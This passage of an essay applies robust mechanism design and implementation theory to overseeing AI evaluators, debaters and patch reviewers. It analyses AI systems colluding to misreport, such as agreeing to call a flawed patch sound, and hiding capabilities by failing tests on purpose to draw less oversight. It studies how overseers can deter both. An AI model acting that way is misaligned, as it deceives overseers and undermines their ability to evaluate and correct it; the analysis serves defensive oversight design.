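Bergemann and Morris show that no other mechanism would work in the third case either, by finding beliefs under which an agent's signal tells it nothing about how much it values the good. Suppose an agent with a signal of 0 is certain that the other two each have a signal of about 0.917. It values the good at 0.6 × 1.833, or 1.1 per unit. An agent with a signal of 1 also values it at 1.1 if it is certain that the others each have a signal of about 0.083, and the formula 1/2 + (1/2 − *θᵢ*)/1.2 gives such a belief for every signal in between. Morris's (2017) lecture slides, *Informationally Robust Implementation*,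 point out that with these beliefs there is always a pooling equilibrium, in which an agent behaves the same way whatever its signal. If every type plays its part in any equilibrium of the game in which everyone is known to value the good at 1.1, nobody has a reason to deviate. The outcome then cannot depend on the signals, whatever messages the mechanism allows and however the designer pays the agents.

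The construction works only if *γ*(*I* − 1) is at least 1. If it is smaller, the signals that an agent must attribute to the others fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

### The contraction property

The general theorem requires agent *i*'s preferences to depend on everyone's payoff types only through a single number *hᵢ*(*θ*), which rises with the agent's own type. Preferences must also satisfy single crossing, meaning that as this number rises, the agent's preference between any two outcomes can switch at most once. In the public-good example, *hᵢ* is the value per unit. If the decision is whether to accept or reject something, *hᵢ* can be the agent's gain from acceptance, provided that gain rises with the agent's own type.

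Let a deception *β* list, for every payoff type of every agent, a set of reports that it might send, always including the truth. The contraction property holds if, for every deception that contains any lie, there are an agent *i*, a type *θᵢ* and a false report *θ′ᵢ* in *βᵢ*(*θᵢ*) such that

sign(*θᵢ* − *θ′ᵢ*) = sign( *hᵢ*(*θᵢ*, *θ₋ᵢ*) − *hᵢ*(*θ′ᵢ*, *θ′₋ᵢ*) )

for all true types *θ₋ᵢ* of the others and all reports *θ′₋ᵢ* that the deception allows those types. In words, at least one agent has a lie that the others' lies cannot offset. If this agent understates its type, then the reports as a whole understate what the outcome is worth to it, whatever the others do.

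Such a lie cannot be a best reply. It produces an outcome suited to an agent with a lower *hᵢ* than this agent has. Under strict ex post incentive compatibility, a slightly higher report would produce the outcome meant for an agent with a slightly higher *hᵢ*, and single crossing ensures that this agent prefers that outcome. The deletion procedure therefore removes the lie. While any lies remain, the contraction property guarantees that another can be removed, so the procedure cannot stop until only truthful reports are left. Bergemann and Morris find it surprising that the argument needs no condition on how the designer's goal varies with the agents' types.

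They also prove the converse for goals that are responsive, meaning that every change in an agent's type alters the desired outcome for at least some types of the other agents. A mechanism with well-behaved (compact) message sets can robustly implement such a goal only if strict ex post incentive compatibility and the contraction property both hold.

When the *hᵢ* are linear, *hᵢ*(*θ*) = *θᵢ* + Σⱼ *γᵢⱼθⱼ*, where *γᵢⱼ* is the weight of *j*'s information in *i*'s payoff. The contraction property then holds if and only if the matrix of absolute values |*γᵢⱼ*|, with zeros on the diagonal, has a spectral radius (here its largest eigenvalue) below 1. Equivalently, for every list of maximum misreports *cᵢ*, not all zero, some agent must have *cᵢ* > Σⱼ |*γᵢⱼ*|*cⱼ*, which means that agent's largest misreport is too big for the others' misreports to justify. If all the weights equal *γ*, the condition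 becomes |*γ*| < 1/(*I* − 1), as in the public-good example.

With two agents and unequal weights, the largest eigenvalue is the square root of |*γ*₁₂*γ*₂₁|, so only the product of the weights has to be below 1. One agent can give the other's information twice the weight of its own if the other gives a weight of less than one half in return. If the agents form a chain, in which each one's payoff depends only on its own information and that of the agents before it, every eigenvalue is zero and the property holds however large the weights are, so it can fail only when the dependence forms a loop. The first agent in the chain has private values, so its lies are eliminated in the first round. The second can then count on an honest report from the first, so its lies are eliminated in the second round.

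Agents with identical interests are the worst placed, because in the linear model they have *γ* = 1, which violates the condition for any group of two or more. Honesty is still an ex post equilibrium for them under any efficient rule. The impossibility theorem of Jehiel and colleagues therefore would not apply to two AI systems with exactly the same valuations, but they would still violate the condition here. Suppose that in the public-good game each of two such systems wrongly expects the other to understate its signal by 0.3. Both overstate by 0.3 to compensate, and the designer supplies 1.2 units too many.

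### Evaluators whose evidence overlaps

The weights *γᵢⱼ* can arise from information alone. Suppose several AI evaluators advise on whether to adopt a new tool. Each evaluator's stake is the sum of a common component, such as the tool's reliability, and a specific component, such as how well the tool suits that evaluator's part of the work. Each evaluator has one noisy reading of its own stake. It can therefore use another evaluator's reading to learn about the common component, and so about its own stake.

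Bergemann and Morris work out the weights for two agents whose components and errors are independent and normally distributed. If the common component has variance *σ*₀², the specific components have variances *σᵢ*² and *σⱼ*², and the errors have variances *τᵢ*² and *τⱼ*², then

*γᵢⱼ* = *σ*₀²*τᵢ*² / (*σ*₀²*τⱼ*² + *σ*₀²*σᵢ*² + *σ*₀²*σⱼ*² + *τⱼ*²*σᵢ*² + *σᵢ*²*σⱼ*²).

An evaluator whose own reading is exact gives no weight to the other evaluator's reading. Otherwise, the weight grows as the other evaluator's reading becomes more accurate and as the specific components shrink.

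Their paper does not mention AI, and the numbers here are invented to show what the formula implies for evaluators. Suppose the common component and the errors each have a variance of 1, and the specific components have a variance of 0.1, so that the evaluators have nearly the same stake. With two evaluators, the weight is 1/1.31, or about 0.76, and each round of deletion shrinks the possible misreports by about a quarter. Two evaluators always pass in this model as long as the specific components vary at all. The denominator of *γ*₁₂ then contains a positive term *σ*₀²*τ*₂² and that of *γ*₂₁ contains *σ*₀²*τ*₁², so the product of the weights is below 1.

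Adding a third evaluator of the same kind removes the guarantee. Repeating the calculation with three readings gives a weight of about 0.71 on each of the others, so the product *γ*(*I* − 1) is 1.42. The extra reading would give the overseer a better estimate if everyone were honest, but each evaluator now has two others whose misreports it may try to correct for. More accurate evaluators would restore the guarantee. If the variance of all three errors falls to 0.2, the product falls to about 0.75. Evaluators with more distinct stakes would also restore it. With specific components of variance 1 and the original errors, the product is one third.

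There is some tension in deriving the weights this way, because the calculation assumes that everybody agrees on how the signals are distributed, which is the sort of common knowledge that robustness was meant to avoid. Bergemann and Morris reply that their results still hold if agents also receive extra information about one another's signals. This information need not fit any common prior, but it must not change what anyone would infer from all the signals together. They call this an "admittedly stark story". For AI evaluators, it would mean that they agree on how reliable each of them is but could hold any views about what each has found.

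Bergemann and Morris also extend their sufficient condition to signals with several dimensions and give an example with two agents and two public goods. Each agent's signal has two parts, each relevant to both goods. Robust implementation works if the two weights on an agent's own signal add up to more than the two on the other agent's signal. But the example is symmetric between the agents and between the goods, and without that symmetry there might not even be ex post incentive compatible payments.

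### What inconsistent beliefs cost

The deletion procedure allows two agents to hold beliefs about each other that could never both be right. To see how much this matters, Bergemann and Morris (2008), in *The role of the common prior in robust implementation*, return to the public good and require the right outcome only in equilibria on type spaces with a common prior. Whether this makes the designer's task easier depends on the sign of *γ*.

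If *γ* is negative, one agent's good news is bad news for the others, and reports are strategic complements, meaning that an agent that expects the others to overstate wants to overstate too. Once |*γ*|(*I* − 1) reaches 1, exaggeration by all agents can sustain itself, even when each is right about what the others are doing. This requires no inconsistency in beliefs, so the condition is the same with or without a common prior.

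If *γ* is positive, reports are strategic substitutes, and an agent overstates only if it expects others to understate. If two agents both overstate, at least one of them must be mistaken. A common prior limits how such mistakes can be spread across agents, so the designer needs a much weaker condition. Every equilibrium on every common-prior type space gives the right outcome for any number of agents, as long as *γ* is between 0 and 1.

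The reason takes only a few lines. Let *dᵢ* be agent *i*'s misreport, its report minus its signal. In equilibrium, *dᵢ* equals −*γ* times *i*'s expectation of the others' total misreport. Multiply both sides by *dᵢ*, average over the common prior and add up over the agents. The result can be arranged as

(1 − *γ*) Σᵢ E[*dᵢ*²] = −*γ* E[(Σᵢ *dᵢ*)²].

The left side cannot be negative if *γ* is below 1, and the right side cannot be positive if *γ* is above 0. Both must therefore be zero, and everyone reports the truth. Where the limits of 0 and 1 constrain a report, the left side is at most equal to the right, and the conclusion is the same. The averaging step requires the common prior. Without it, agents *i* and *j* would each have their own average of *dᵢdⱼ*, and the terms could not be collected.

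Comparing the two conditions shows how much the limit on *γ* tightens when agents' beliefs may be inconsistent. With a common prior, the limit is 1 for two, three or eleven agents. Without one, it stays at 1 for two agents but drops to 0.5 for three and 0.1 for eleven. Three agents with *γ* = 0.6 therefore report honestly in every common-prior equilibrium, but belief-free deletion removes nothing. Whether agents' beliefs are consistent thus matters much more to a designer with a large panel than to a designer with two agents.

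When interests are identical (*γ* = 1), the left side of the same equation is zero, so the misreports must cancel out and the amount of the public good is right even if the individual reports are wrong. The two systems that both overstated by 0.3 produced the wrong amount because each was certain of something false about the other. Under a common prior, they could not both have been certain of those false beliefs.

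A designer who cannot assume a common prior may be able to produce some of its effect by letting each agent see what others do before it acts. Bergemann and Morris mention their work on an ascending auction, in which watching one another drop out as the price rises aligns the bidders' beliefs.

### Would a cleverer mechanism help?

The auction with interdependent values satisfies the contraction property, since each of the two bidders weights the other's signal by only 0.5. Exaggeration survived there because it did not lower a losing bidder's payoff, so honesty was only weakly best. To fix this, the overseer can run the usual auction almost always and, with a small probability *ε*, a different procedure in which a bidder's chance of getting the object rises steadily with its report. In the version that Morris describes, a bidder who gets the object this way pays half its own report plus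 *γ* times the others' reports. Every exaggeration then lowers the bidder's expected payoff. The best report follows the same formula as in the public-good example, and with a factor of 0.5 the possible misreports fall below 0.01 after seven rounds. The drawback is a small probability that the object does not go to the bidder who values it most.

This is a form of virtual implementation, which requires the right outcome only with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes. Allowing this small chance of a wrong outcome usually helps the designer a great deal if she knows the agents' beliefs, but only a little if she doesn't. According to Bergemann and Morris, in the environments they study, it weakens the requirement of strict ex post incentive compatibility to ordinary ex post incentive compatibility, but the contraction property is still necessary.

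In the environments Bergemann and Morris study, elaborate mechanisms also do no better than asking agents for their types. The older literature on full implementation got its positive results by asking for more than types. In an integer game, for instance, agents who object to the proposed outcome also name a number, and whoever names the highest gets their way. Such games eliminate bad equilibria because no agent can settle on a best reply. Bergemann and Morris explain that elaborate mechanisms work by exploiting common knowledge among the agents, and a robust mechanism can assume little of it.

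Outside those environments, elaborate mechanisms may still help. Bergemann and Morris (2011), in *Robust implementation in general mechanisms*, drop the special structure and find that a condition called robust monotonicity is necessary and, with mild extra assumptions, sufficient. Morris explains it with whistle-blowers. Suppose first that the agents all know the true state but have agreed to act as if it were another one. The designer can break the agreement if there is a reward that one agent prefers, in the true state, to the outcome chosen for the reported state, but would not prefer if the reported state were true. An agent would then take the reward only if the group were deceiving the designer. Eric Maskin's classic condition for implementation in Nash equilibrium requires such a reward for every deception that leads to a wrong outcome.

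When types are private and beliefs unknown, the whistle-blower may hold any belief about the others' true types, provided that those types could have sent the reports it sees under the deception. For every such belief, there must be a reward that tempts it to expose the deception. No type of that agent may want the reward when the others' reports are true, because the offer would then disrupt honest play. Robust monotonicity, which is strictly stronger than Maskin's condition, requires such a whistle-blower for every deception that could change the outcome. The simple mechanism sufficed in the public-good game because it already offered these rewards. An agent could always claim the outcome that goes with a slightly more honest report.

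The choice of solution concept also matters in mechanisms this general. *Robust Implementation in Rationalizable Strategies in General Mechanisms* (Kunimoto and Saran, 2020) requires every rationalizable strategy on every type space to give the right outcome, whereas Bergemann and Morris require this of every equilibrium. Kunimoto and Saran find that, across all type spaces, designers can implement more social choice functions in rationalizable strategies than in equilibrium. This is surprising because more strategies are rationalizable than are part of an equilibrium, which should make the rationalizable requirement harder to meet. It is harder to meet on a single type space with complete information, where designers can implement strictly more social choice functions in Nash equilibrium.

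Full implementation requires that a solution exist on every type space and that every solution give the right outcome. Across all type spaces, the second requirement is the same for equilibrium and rationalizability, because any rationalizable message is an equilibrium message on some type space. But a mechanism with infinitely many messages can have rationalizable strategies on a type space where it has no equilibrium, so some goals are robustly implementable in rationalizable strategies but not in equilibrium. A weaker form of robust monotonicity is necessary and almost sufficient for robust implementation in rationalizable strategies.

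For robust full implementation, the choice between equilibrium and rationalizability makes no difference if the goal is responsive. It also makes no difference if the mechanism is finite, because a finite mechanism always has an equilibrium. An oversight protocol in which AI systems exchange texts of limited length from a fixed vocabulary is a finite mechanism.

In the results above, agents initially know only their own payoff types. *Robust Mechanism Design on Networks with Externalities* (Makihara, 2026) studies agents who also know some of the others' types. A principal wants to give a good to whichever agent values it most, but cannot use payments. Each agent knows its own valuation and those of its neighbours in a network, and everyone benefits somewhat when the good goes to an agent with a higher valuation. The principal can guarantee the right allocation under all beliefs if and only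 if at least two agents are connected to everybody else. She can then compare these agents' reports and withhold part of the good when they disagree. One such agent is enough if she can assume that agents avoid weakly dominated strategies, meaning those that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. If she only requires honesty to be an ex post equilibrium, it is enough that no agent is isolated.

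## Can systems that know the answer, but only want to win, be made to reveal it?

The agents in the previous section each knew something that the others did not. But if two debaters have both read a long document and the judge has not, both may know whether it supports a claim, and each may know that the other knows. Economists call this complete information. The state of the world is common knowledge among the agents, but the designer (here, the judge) does not know it. She can compare the agents' reports about the same fact, but she cannot tell which report is false when they conflict, or whether the agents are all lying when they agree.

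### Who gains from exposing a lie?

Suppose three AI systems have reviewed a software patch, which is either sound or flawed. The overseer wants to run a limited trial if the patch is sound and reject it if it is flawed. Each system has the following (invented) payoffs.

| | Full rollout | Limited trial | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Patch is sound** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **Patch is flawed** | 2 | 0 | 1 |

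The systems always like a full rollout best. They prefer a trial to a rejection if the patch is sound, and a rejection to a trial if it is flawed, because the trial would expose the flaw.

If the patch is flawed and all three report that it is sound, the overseer orders a trial, which is worth 0 to them. Suppose she lets one of them ask for a rejection instead. It gains 1 by asking, but would have lost 1 if the patch had been sound. She can therefore infer from the request that the other two lied.

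Maskin's whistle-blower condition, usually called Maskin monotonicity, requires such an offer for every lie that would change the outcome. As Xiong (2023), in *Rationalizable implementation of social choice functions*, defines it, for every pair of states *θ* and *θ′* with *f*(*θ*) ≠ *f*(*θ′*) there must be an agent *i* and an outcome *y*, possibly a lottery, such that

*uᵢ*(*f*(*θ*), *θ*) ≥ *uᵢ*(*y*, *θ*) and *uᵢ*(*y*, *θ′*) > *uᵢ*(*f*(*θ*), *θ′*).

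Here *θ* is the state the group reports and *θ′* is the true state. Strict Maskin monotonicity makes the first inequality strict as well, so asking for *y* would make the agent worse off if the report were true.

Every goal that a designer can fully implement in Nash equilibrium satisfies the first version. In state *θ*, some equilibrium gives *f*(*θ*). The same messages cannot be an equilibrium in state *θ′*, because they would give the wrong outcome. Some agent must therefore gain in *θ′* by switching to another message, which leads to outcome *y*. The same switch would not benefit that agent in *θ*, where the original messages are an equilibrium.

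Rationalizability requires the strict version, and Xiong's proofs show why. Suppose a message survives deletion in state *θ* because it is a best reply to some belief about the others' surviving messages. If the mechanism works, an agent who holds that belief and sends that message is certain of the outcome *f*(*θ*). Any other message that did equally well under that belief would also survive, so it would also have to give *f*(*θ*). A message that leads to any other outcome must therefore leave the agent strictly worse off in *θ*. If no agent preferred any such alternative to *f*(*θ*) in *θ′*, every message that survives in *θ* would also survive in *θ′*, and the designer would get *f*(*θ*) in both states.

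### A mechanism for three systems

*Rationalizable implementation* (Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux, 2011) proves that strict Maskin monotonicity is necessary for rationalizable implementation under complete information. With at least three agents, it is also sufficient if the goal meets two further conditions. The goal must be responsive, which here means that it selects a different outcome in every state, and it must satisfy "no worst alternative", which means that it never gives any agent its worst outcome. The patch example satisfies all of these conditions.

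The proof uses a mechanism that Xiong describes in three cases. Each system reports a state, a positive whole number *n*, and what it would choose if given a choice.

If all the systems report the same state, the overseer carries out *f* for that state. *Rationalizable Implementation of Correspondences* (Kunimoto and Serrano, 2016) uses a related mechanism in which agreement also requires everyone to name the number 1. The walk-through below adopts that rule.

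If all but one agree, the lone objector may choose any outcome that would be no better for it than *f*(*θ*) if the reported state *θ* were true. It gets its choice with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. Otherwise it gets a fallback outcome, which is worse for it than its best permitted choice, whatever the true state.

In all other cases, the system that names the largest number chooses any outcome and gets it with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*. With probability 1/*n*, the overseer instead picks an outcome that no system ranks first in any state.

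Suppose the patch is flawed and a system is sure that the other two will report it as sound. If it agrees, the result is a trial, worth 0. If it objects, its best choice is a coin toss between a full rollout and a rejection. The rules permit the toss because it would be worth no more than a trial if the patch were sound, when the toss would be worth 1. Since the patch is flawed, the toss is worth 1.5. With rejection as the fallback, the system expects 1.45 if it names 10 and 1.495 if it names 100. So it never joins a lie it expects both others to tell. If it expects both to report the flaw honestly, an objection is worth less than the 1 it gets from agreeing.

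A system might also expect the others to disagree with each other. It would then be in an integer game, where it has no best reply, so this expectation cannot justify any message. A system can therefore justify a report only by being certain that all the others will agree with it, and no system can justify "sound" in that way. The only messages left are honest reports with the number 1.

### What if there is a largest number?

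This argument would fail if the systems could not name a number above 10. All three could then name 10 and ask for a full rollout, and a flawed patch would go out with 90% probability. This is an equilibrium, because whatever one system does, the other two still name 10 and ask for a full rollout. Without the cap, this plan fails only because each system would rather name 11, which raises the chance of a rollout from 90% to about 91%. An AI system with a limit on the length of its output always has a largest number it can write.

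Economists have made the same objection for decades. Matthew Jackson proposed in 1992 that researchers look for mechanisms without such features in more specific environments, according to *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2022). The modulo game is a finite substitute in which the agents' numbers jointly determine who gets to choose. It doesn't meet the objection, because it too relies on having no equilibrium in definite choices. Jackson also gave an example of a Maskin monotonic goal that no finite mechanism can implement if agents can randomize.

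The goal can be achieved if the designer can use lotteries and make agents pay or receive money when they disagree. Chen and colleagues show that Maskin monotonicity is then necessary and sufficient for implementation in Nash equilibrium by a finite mechanism, even when agents randomize. No money changes hands in equilibrium. Each agent reports its own preferences in place of a number, and also reports everyone's preferences. The rules ensure that the reports in any unwanted equilibrium would have to be true, and cross-checking them would then rule that equilibrium out.

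Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Rationalizable implementation in finite mechanisms*, obtain a similar result for rationalizable strategies, using a version of monotonicity from the 2011 paper. Their mechanism is finite, with a small message space, and makes no transfers in any rationalizable profile. AI developers may find the assumption about transfers easier to meet than governments do, since training rewards need not cost money.

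Finite mechanisms usually depend on such an assumption. *Börgers’s Open Question Resolved* (2025) claims the first positive result without one, for three or more outcomes and under a different solution concept, but finds an impossibility with only two outcomes. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) lists finite and direct mechanisms under incomplete information among the main unsolved problems.

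### Debate does not fit the 2011 conditions

A debate that ends in a win for one side and a loss for the other violates the "no worst alternative" condition, because the loser always gets its worst outcome. Xiong shows that in a state where an agent already expects its worst outcome, it cannot do worse by changing its message, so in any mechanism that works, every message it could send is rationalizable. The designer should ignore the agent in that state, but she doesn't know which state has occurred.

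His solution is to count a report as agreed when all the agents make it, ignoring any that would get their worst outcome in the reported state. The designer then needs a condition stronger than strict monotonicity. She must be able to order the states, ending with the true one, and rule out the false ones in turn. For each false state, some agent must gain by exposing it, and that agent must not get its worst outcome in that state or any later one. A further condition covers states in which only one agent's report counts. In debate, the designer could avoid these conditions by adding a fine worse than losing, which she never imposes when the debaters agree.

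Debate also violates responsiveness. "Accept" is the right verdict in many states, and a debater may be unsure which of them its opponent will report. Suppose a claim is true and passages A and B of a document both appear to support it. If reporting either passage is rationalizable, one debater may report A and another B, and the mechanism treats this as a conflict even though both reports call for the same verdict. This problem does not arise in Nash equilibrium because each debater correctly predicts what the others will report.

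The remedy is to group states that call for the same outcome and treat reports of states in the same group as agreement. When the true state lies outside the group, some agent must be able to expose every report in it as false. Bergemann, Morris and Tercieux require a single alternative that works against all of these reports. Xiong lets the alternative vary with the state that the other agents report, and proves that this weaker condition is necessary and sufficient when "no worst alternative" holds.

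Debate usually has only two players, which causes another difficulty. *An Iterative Approach to Rationalizable Implementation* (Jain, Korpela and Lombardi, 2022) constructs a two-player goal that meets the 2011 conditions for three or more players and is implementable in Nash equilibrium, but not in rationalizable strategies. In Nash equilibrium, the designer can punish the players for mismatched reports, since matching reports never trigger the punishment. Under rationalizability, two mismatched reports can both be reasonable, and they must then produce the right outcome. In the example, this requirement makes the same pair of reports an equilibrium in a third state, where the outcome is wrong.

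Jain and colleagues give a condition, iterative monotonicity, that is necessary and sufficient for rationalizable implementation with two or more players. For each state, an algorithm builds up a set of states that each player might reasonably report. The condition holds if these sets never overlap for states that call for different outcomes.

The designer's task can be much easier if she accepts several outcomes. Kunimoto and Serrano show this with two agents and a finite mechanism. Their smallest version has four outcomes, *a*₁ to *a*₄. All four are acceptable in the first state, but only *a*₄ is in the second. The agents' preferences are the same in both states, except that agent 2 ranks *a*₂ second in the first state and last in the second. Maskin monotonicity fails because *a*₁ is no longer acceptable in the second state, even though neither agent likes it any less and so neither has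 a reason to object to it.

Nevertheless, the following rules work. Each agent has several ordinary messages and one special message. If both send the special message, the outcome is *a*₄. If only one does, it is *a*₃, and if neither does, it is *a*₁ or *a*₂. In the second state, the second agent prefers *a*₄ and *a*₃ to the rest, so it sends the special message whatever it expects the first agent to do. The first agent then sends it too, because it likes *a*₄ best and *a*₃ least. In the first state, the second agent prefers *a*₂ to *a*₃ and may send an ordinary message in the hope of getting *a*₂. All messages are rationalizable in this state, and every outcome they lead to is acceptable. Kunimoto and Serrano call the underlying condition set-monotonicity. For goals with one right outcome in each state, it reduces to Maskin monotonicity.

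### Systems that care only about winning

The three systems that reviewed the patch could expose one another because the value they put on a trial depended on whether the patch was sound. But a debater that only wants to win prefers winning to losing whether the claim is true or false, and it values a given reward equally in both cases.

If preferences are the same in every state, Maskin monotonicity allows only a constant verdict, because no outcome can be worse than *f*(*θ*) in one state and better than it in another. The game's messages, rules and payoffs are the same in every state, so its equilibria and rationalizable strategies are too. Any set of messages that leads to "accept" when the claim is true is still available, and equally attractive, when the claim is false.

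Partial implementation is still possible. An overseer could reward three systems for agreeing with one another, and honest agreement would be an equilibrium. But agreement on the opposite answer would also be an equilibrium, with the same reward.

Larger prizes, additional rounds and tolerance for small errors do not change this. In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) point out that two well-known ways around Maskin monotonicity have no effect if the agents' preferences over outcomes do not vary with the state. One is to use a stronger form of equilibrium in games with several stages, and the other is to settle for virtual implementation.

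The argument assumes that the outcome depends only on what the systems say, and that they can say anything in any state without penalty. The researchers who proposed debate would reject this, since they hope that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If the judge can look up a quotation or check a line of algebra, the same statement may win when it is true and lose when it is false. The debaters' preferences over what to say then depend on the state, provided they agree on how the judge will react. But if the judge responds only to how persuasive the text is, and the systems can argue either side equally persuasively, debate can't guarantee anything better than giving the same verdict in every state.

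### A check that is right 60% of the time

The overseer can make the systems' preferences depend on the truth with an independent check, even one that is often wrong. Suppose a check gives the right verdict on a claim 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and the overseer pays a system 1 if the check agrees with its report. A truthful reporter expects 0.6 and a liar expects 0.4. (This is an illustration rather than a published result, and it assumes that the systems know how accurate the check is.)

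The reward for matching the check has to be large if the system also cares about the verdict. Suppose the reward is *R*, the system gains *s* if a false claim is accepted, and it might decide the verdict. If the check is right 60% of the time, honesty is worth 0.6*R* and lying is worth 0.4*R* + *s*, so *R* must be more than 5*s*. If the check is right 90% of the time, *R* need only be more than 1.25*s*.

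The 2011 mechanism can work with much smaller payments. Suppose a claim is false, but all the systems report that it is true. The overseer can let one of them keep the "accept" verdict and add a bet on the check, in which the system wins 1 if the check rejects the claim and loses 1 if the check approves it. Because the claim is false, the system gains 0.2 on average from the bet, whereas it would lose 0.2 if the claim were true. The bet does not alter the verdict, so the system's stake in the verdict does not affect whether it takes the bet. The opposite bet works if the systems report that a true claim is false.

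Strict Maskin monotonicity therefore holds however much the systems want to win. It also holds if the bet is a hundredth as large or the check is right only 51% of the time. The overseer can satisfy "no worst alternative" with a fine, and responsiveness holds because there are only two states and two verdicts. The theorem then applies if there are at least three systems. The overseer has to run the check only if someone objects. This check only has to make it profitable to expose other systems' lies, whereas the audit in the game between the answerer and the checker had to make lying unprofitable by itself.

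A check that is right 60% of the time on average may still reward lying. Suppose it approves 90% of true claims but also 70% of false ones. When a claim is false, a system paid 1 for matching the check expects 0.7 from lying and only 0.3 from honesty. The overseer can correct for this bias by paying 4 when the system and the check both reject a claim, and 1 when both approve it. Honesty then earns an expected 0.9 if the claim is true, compared with 0.4 for lying, and 1.2 if it is false, compared with 0.7. But the overseer must know the bias to set these payments, and the systems must agree with her about it. A system that thinks the check is usually wrong about a particular claim would reject that claim even when it is true, because it expects the check to reject it too.

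### Evidence that a liar cannot produce

Debaters may also be able to show things that would not exist if they were lying, such as a passage in a document or an input that makes a program crash. Kartik and Tercieux add evidence of this kind to the theory. Each agent sends messages as before and may also submit evidence, which can be harder to produce in some states than in others. The designer can reward or punish a submission but cannot force one.

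When agents can submit evidence, a weaker condition called evidence monotonicity replaces Maskin monotonicity. Suppose the designer could choose the evidence as well as the outcome, and paired the desired outcome in each state with evidence that the agents can submit in that state without losing utility. The condition holds if some such pairing is Maskin monotonic with respect to the agents' preferences over outcomes and evidence together. A rule can therefore choose different outcomes in two states where the agents rank the outcomes identically, as long as submitting the evidence paired with one state would lower their utility in the other.

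Evidence monotonicity is necessary for Nash implementation. It is also sufficient with three or more agents if, whatever the outcome and the state, at least two agents would prefer something else. This implies that, under the same conditions, the designer can implement any social choice function if even one agent has a small preference for reporting the state truthfully.

Kartik and Tercieux find that when fabricating evidence is prohibitively difficult and agents' preferences over outcomes do not change with the state, the designer must be able to reward agents for evidence. To see why, suppose the systems in the patch example want the patch accepted whether or not it is flawed. They can demonstrate a flaw by running the code, but they cannot demonstrate that there is none. The overseer accepts the patch unless someone shows a flaw. Without a reward, all three systems keep quiet about flaws.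 If the reward for demonstrating a flaw is worth more to them than acceptance, showing a flaw is each system's best choice whatever it expects the others to do, and silence becomes good evidence that the patch is sound. In debate, a system already gets such a reward for showing a flaw in its opponent's argument.

*Implementation with partial provability* (Ben-Porath and Lipman, 2012) studies evidence that agents cannot fabricate but that may prove only part of what they claim. It shows that a simple condition on the evidence is necessary for implementation when preferences are the same in every state. With at least three agents, the condition is also sufficient for any preferences if the designer can make small payments beyond those the goal requires. According to the abstract, the results also hold when agents can forge evidence, as long as forgery has some cost, however small. This matters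 for AI systems, which can invent convincing documents but may find it harder to invent a test result that the overseer can reproduce.

*Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021) shows that a designer who can randomize and has at least three agents can implement a goal in Nash equilibrium, with arbitrarily small payments, if and only if the goal is measurable with respect to the evidence. Measurable here means, roughly, that the desired outcome differs between two states only if the available evidence does too.

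The payments can be small because the mechanism divides the decision into many rounds. In the first round, the agents report the state and submit evidence, which affect only a small part of the outcome. In each later round, they are supposed to repeat the first report, and the first agent to depart from it pays a fine. For instance, if each of 100 rounds controls 1% of the outcome, a fine slightly above 1% of an agent's stake is enough to deter it from departing first. The argument requires every agent to reason through the whole sequence.

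### Concealing capabilities

Evidence can also concern what an AI system can do. Bergemann and colleagues' 2026 framework represents this evidence with a verification order on the agent's possible types. Type *t* ranks at least as high as type *t̂* if *t* can pass every evaluation that *t̂* can pass. A system can then claim to be its own type or any type below it. For example, a capable system can hide its ability by failing a coding test on purpose, but an incapable system cannot pass the test to appear capable.

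They require the order to be reflexive and transitive. Reflexivity means that a system can always prove its own type. Transitivity means that if a system can pass for a second type, and the second can pass for a third, then the first can also pass for the third. They acknowledge that transitivity is the stronger assumption, but consider it reasonable for certificates that an agent can withhold and cannot fabricate.

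The verification order reduces the number of lies the overseer has to deter. If there are three levels of capability, a system could misreport its level in six ways, but in three of them it would claim a level it cannot demonstrate. In the other three it would underperform, and the overseer must make sure it doesn't gain by doing so. If the system wants only reward, she can give it more for each higher level it demonstrates, and it will show everything it can do, whatever it believes about the other systems. If it also gains from appearing weak, perhaps because the overseer watches weak systems less closely, the extra reward has to exceed that gain.

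However, these evaluations do not verify particular answers. A system that passes a difficult test has shown that it can find answers of that kind, but it can still misreport the answer to the question being asked.

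## How much damage can a small doubt about others' beliefs do?

The three systems that reviewed the patch had common knowledge of whether it was flawed. Real systems would fall a little short of this, since one might have misread a line of code or might suspect that another had. Robust implementation covers such cases, but it also covers beliefs that no agent is likely to hold. As a compromise, a designer might model the agents' beliefs and ask for a guarantee that holds even if the model is slightly wrong. How much this helps depends on what counts as slightly wrong, and under the most common definition it helps surprisingly little.

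### The electronic mail game

Two players can know a great deal about each other's knowledge and still behave quite differently from players with common knowledge. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed this with a coordinated attack problem. The numbers below come from a version in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007).

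Each player chooses whether to attack. If both attack, each gets *θ*. A player that attacks alone gets *θ* − 1, and a player that does not attack gets 0. If it is common knowledge that *θ* = 0.4, there is an equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does. Attacking is then worthwhile for a player that believes there is more than a 60% chance the other will attack.

Now suppose that *θ* is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only player 1 sees which. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer automatically sends player 2 a message. Player 2's computer confirms receipt, player 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. The network loses each message with probability 1/2, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer sent and chooses an action.

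If *θ* is −0.4, player 1 does not attack, since attacking would lose money whatever player 2 did. If player 2 has received no message, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that *θ* is −0.4, because the prior probability of −0.4 is 1/2 and the probability that a first message was sent and lost is 1/4. Player 2 therefore doesn't attack either.

Suppose player 1 knows *θ* is 0.4 but has received no confirmation. The network lost either its message (probability 1/2) or the reply (probability 1/4), so there is a two-thirds chance that player 2 received nothing and will not attack. Attacking is worth at most 0.4 − 0.667 = −0.267. A player 2 that has received one message and no answer to its confirmation faces the same odds, as does every later type of either player, so neither player attacks, however many messages get through.

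A better network does not solve the problem. If it loses only 1% of messages, an average of 100 messages go out when *θ* is 0.4. But a player whose last message went unanswered still thinks the network is slightly more likely to have lost that message than the reply, because the reply could be lost only if the message arrived. The odds are 1 to 0.99, so the player gives the other at most a 49.7% chance of attacking, which is less than the 60% it needs to attack.

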